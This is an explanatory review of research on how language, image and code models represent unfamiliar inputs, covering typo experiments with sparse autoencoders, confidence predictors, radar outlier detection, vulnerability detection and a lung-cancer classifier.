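Most of the evidence so far comes from image encoders. A language model also turns its input into vectors, one at each layer for every token (a word, part of a word or a single character). Training it to predict the next token favors keeping many details that an image classifier could discard. Large language models are also harder to study, because their training text is so broad that researchers can rarely be sure an input is unfamiliar.

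### Misspelled stories

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own model, a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters that read one character at a time. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. They then misspelled a chosen share of the words in new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capital letters.

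They examined the model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder, which they had trained on vectors from clean stories. From a vector x, it computes a list of features z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps the number of active features low.

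When every word contained a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more distinct features in a late layer than the clean versions did. The increase was almost proportional to the share of misspelled words. Reconstruction error rose too, and the researchers combined the two effects in an energy score:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength. The table gives average scores.

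| Text | Energy score |
|---|---|
| Stories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with half the words misspelled | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

With 80% of words misspelled, the energy score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 98.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 78.4% for entropy. With 20% misspelled, the figures were 81.5%, 76.2% and 57.3%. The network therefore did not map heavily misspelled text onto its training representations. The layers largely agreed on which stories were unfamiliar, so the difference persisted to the end of the network. This may be because a model that predicts characters has to represent spelling.

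Of the four responses, off-subspace departure fits these results best. The vectors activated features that clean text seldom activates, and the autoencoder still reconstructed the vectors less accurately. Shrinkage would normally have the opposite effect, because a shorter vector activates fewer features and has a smaller reconstruction error.

However, the measurements don't rule out extrapolation. If the biases b were zero, doubling the length of x would double every feature's strength and quadruple the squared error. With negative biases, a longer vector could also activate additional features. Vector lengths would help separate the two explanations, but Suresh and colleagues did not report them. The feature count also covers a whole story, so it could rise because different misspellings activate different features, even if no single vector activates more than usual.

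### More features but fewer active entries

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (March 2026) seems to have found the opposite, that the further an input lies from what a language model has learned, the fewer entries of its last hidden layer carry most of the activity. The proposed explanation is that training gradually spreads the representation of a familiar pattern over many entries, and that this spreading remains incomplete for rare or new patterns. The result resembles Dietterich and Guyer's finding that new classes of object activate fewer entries in an image classifier.

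The two language model results can both be true, because one counts the active entries in a vector and the other counts the sparse autoencoder features needed to represent it. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned one feature pointing along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). The familiar vector (3, 3) has two active entries but needs only the first feature, while the unfamiliar vector (4, 0) has one active entry but needs both features. The studies also examined different layers, with Suresh and colleagues working mostly on layers before the last. Neither count determines a vector's length, so a sparser representation is not necessarily smaller.

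### Typos in larger models

Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder for one of its layers. They added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell. The researchers could not check this in the other two models because they had no access to their internal vectors.

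The effect was weaker on a version of the test designed to exclude questions the models might have seen in training. On that version, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy only from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of features by about 10%. Some of the larger drop on the original test may therefore have occurred because typos disrupted Llama's recall of memorised questions.

These results show that typos change both the features and the answers, but not that the extra features cause the errors. A typo can also cause errors by removing information the model needs. Suresh and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by moving unfamiliar representations towards familiar ones. They took passages that speech recognition software had transcribed with errors, and trained small additions to Llama's weights to move each noisy passage's features towards the average for clean passages.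 The table gives the share of questions about the passages that Llama answered exactly right.

| Passages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With transcription errors | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Clean | 60.0% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the noisy passages and by 7.9 points on the clean ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Suresh and colleagues present the gain on noisy passages as a correction of the shift, but most of it seems to come from something that helps with both kinds of passage, such as practice with the format, rather than from bringing unfamiliar representations back to familiar ones.

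### Models that predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined how a language model's confidence changes with distance from its training data. They trained ten open-weight models to predict how well they would answer a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

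The study compares confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not they favour the correct option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A predictor that tracks consistency would be confident about this question, and one that tracks accuracy would not.

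The researchers first asked each model to state its chance of being right, and these estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then trained small additions to each model's weights, together with a linear read-out of its final vector, to predict accuracy. The correlation on test questions rose to 0.73, though some of this improvement may come from replacing a written estimate with a read-out.

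What the predictions tracked depended on the subject. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, they had the following correlations:

| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, which were close to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set. The medical test questions covered separate topics, such as ophthalmology, and the predictor was often confident on them when the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. Across the ten models, predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but tracked consistency on science and medicine.

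Yax and colleagues also measured each test question's average distance to its 100 nearest training questions. As this distance grew, the predictions moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. They computed the distances using vectors from a separate embedding model, not from any of the ten models tested. The result therefore describes how outputs change with a question's similarity to the training questions, but does not show where the tested models place unfamiliar questions among their own representations.

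The read-out uses internal vectors, but its success or failure doesn't show where those vectors lie either. An unfamiliar question could have a clearly unusual vector that still contains a usable signal of consistency. On arithmetic, the read-out's predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but moving it to the middle of the network mostly removed that difference. Predictions on the other subjects still followed consistency after the move. The training also changed the weights so much that the adapted networks could no longer answer questions, so their vectors may differ from those of the original models, whose answers they were predicting.

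The predictors' strong correlation with consistency shows that they still used the question when it was unfamiliar. If they had fully returned to their optimal constant solution, they would have predicted roughly the average training accuracy for every unfamiliar question. The correlation does not rule out a partial move towards that average.

### Radar images that are unusual but easy

People who build applied systems often hope to detect likely errors by measuring how far an input's representation is from those of the training data. In a November 2025 study, Rainey and colleagues tested this idea with 50 ResNet-20 classifiers for radar images and examined four of them closely. They trained the networks on simulated images of ten kinds of target, adding so much random noise that the targets became hard to see. Training with this noise raised the networks' accuracy on a set of real radar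 images from 11–26% to 73–92%.

The researchers then scaled all vectors to unit length and measured the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbour in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the reference images as outliers. The table gives the range across the four networks.

| Images | Flagged as outliers | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on unflagged | Accuracy on flagged |
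|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, clean | 48–92% | 91–99% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real, much higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% | 36–100% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of objects | 100% | none | none | none |
| Random noise | 100% | none | none | none |

The last two rows have no accuracy value because none of the ten classes is correct for those images. Every photograph and every image of pure noise was an outlier, so these encoders did not project them fully onto the training data.

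The radar images show that an input can be unusual without being difficult. The networks flagged clean simulated images as unusual much more often than real ones, but classified the clean images more accurately. The clean images were unfamiliar because the training images had all been noisy, but removing the noise also made the targets easier to recognise. One of the networks was more accurate on the clean images it flagged than on the rest.

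Distance was more useful within a single dataset. On real images from a similar angle, each of the four networks was 10 to 24 percentage points more accurate on unflagged images than on flagged ones. A detector might therefore help rank real radar images by risk, but the same threshold would needlessly reject most of the clean simulated images.

Distance was also a poor way to choose between networks. Of the four, the one that flagged the most high-angle images also classified them best, with 81% correct. Across all 50 networks, accuracy correlated significantly with the share of unflagged images only for real images from a similar angle, and that correlation was weak (0.36).

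The test cannot identify which response made an image unusual. The outliers' vectors must differ from those of the reference images in direction, but they may also have shrunk or grown, and distances between unit-length vectors don't measure that change. A clean image's vector might align more closely with its class's features than any noisy image's, while a photograph's might point in a direction the classifier hardly uses. Both images would be outliers, but only the clean one would be easy to classify.

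### Distance and error in software code

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, October 2026) found a clearer link between distance and error. The researchers collected 8,065 pairs of code fragments, each made up of a fragment with a security flaw and the same fragment after programmers had fixed it. The task was to tell flawed code from fixed code, which is hard because the two often differ by only a few characters. CodeBERT, an encoder for source code, got 61% of the test fragments right, and the much larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 63%.

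The researchers rescaled the representations so that every main direction had the same variance, then measured the distance from each test fragment to its nearest training fragment. They sorted the test fragments into ten equal groups by this distance. CodeBERT's accuracy was 83% in the nearest group and 48%, about the same as guessing, in the farthest.

Distance was a weak guide to individual errors, despite that seemingly large difference. Its AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones was only 59%, and 56% when CodeBERT's distances were used with Qwen's errors. Confidence alone would have been a poor indicator of Qwen's decline in accuracy, which fell from 68% in the nearest group to 54% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

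CodeBERT's accuracy depended on the kind of shift as well as its size. Flaws disclosed in 2024, which the researchers had kept out of training, had the largest average distance (0.705), and CodeBERT classified 57% of those fragments correctly. Fragments from software projects it had not seen were closer, at about 0.65, but its accuracy on them was only 52%. Accuracy also differed between flaws at similar average distances. It was 72% for writing outside the bounds of a memory block (0.546) and 54% for using memory after releasing it (0.566).

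Some errors seem to result from overlap between fixed and flawed code. CodeBERT was more likely to call fixed code flawed when it lay closer to flawed training examples than to fixed ones. The false alarm rate was 9.4% for the tenth of fixed fragments with the least flawed surroundings and 58.8% for the tenth with the most flawed surroundings. A detector that measures only an input's distance from the training data as a whole would miss this problem, because these fragments can lie very close to flawed training examples.

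The results for pairs fit the same explanation. In unfamiliar projects, CodeBERT classified both the flawed and the fixed fragment correctly in only 18.9% of pairs, although independent random guesses would get both right in 25%. If an encoder gives the two fragments almost the same vector, the classifier gives them the same label and gets exactly one right. Accuracy on single fragments then stays near 50%, while the share of fully correct pairs can fall towards zero.

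Ievtushenko and colleagues also compared layers, and found that the distances detected unfamiliar code best in layer 3 of 12, with an AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 70.8% in the last layer. They attribute the decline to training on the task, which they say collapses the differences in the upper layers. Their own results make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. The 73.9% came from a CodeBERT with no training on the task, and the 70.8% seems to be the best last-layer score of all the versions tested, so the score must have declined between these layers even without that training.

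The choice of layer also limits what the study shows about the classifier. CodeBERT classifies from its last layer, but the main distances are measured in layer 3. A fragment could be far from the training data in layer 3 but lie among it in the last layer. As in the radar study, the distance ignores vector length.

### Normal tissue in a cancer classifier

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026) presents TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer in microscope slides. It has a distance-aware encoder and can withhold a diagnosis. Each slide is too large to process at once, so the system divides it into small tiles and combines the results.

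TRUECAM uses SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, to discourage feature collapse. It also removes tiles that do not help to distinguish the two cancers. Its last step, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The designers use labelled slides to set the threshold for including a diagnosis, so that the set contains the right answer for about 95% of new patients. This guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the patients who provided those slides.

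To break that condition, the researchers added slides of normal tissue from near lung tumours, for which both diagnoses are wrong. In a test with equal numbers of cancer and normal slides, the sets from an Inception-v3 network contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time. This is close to the 47.5% expected if the sets were right for 95% of the cancer slides and none of the normal ones. Filtering out the slides that TRUECAM flagged as unfamiliar raised the figure to 93.1%, but catching 98% of the normal slides meant also rejecting 13.1% of the cancer slides.

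The researchers compared two scores for detecting normal slides. One used the uncertainty from the Gaussian process, and the other was one minus the average softmax confidence over the tiles. The table gives each score's AUROC for Inception-v3 and for UNI and CONCH, two encoders pretrained on large, varied collections of tissue images.

| Encoder | Gaussian process uncertainty | Softmax confidence |
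|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| UNI | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| CONCH | 99.3% | 85.4% |

These results do not show that the encoder placed normal tissue outside the training data. Cancer slides also contain normal tissue, and the researchers labelled every training tile with its slide's type of cancer. Similar normal tiles therefore appeared under both labels, which would train the classifier to give them low confidence. A wholly normal slide could then get low confidence because its tiles overlap with these training tiles. In that case, projection would help the detector rather than hinder it.

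The design also leaves it unclear how spectral normalisation affects the encoder. Zhang and colleagues applied it only to the new layers above the pretrained UNI and CONCH encoders. They left it out for two other pretrained models because they judged that the representations already preserved distances well. The high scores for UNI and CONCH may owe more to their broad training, which could have included normal tissue, than to any constraint against feature collapse.
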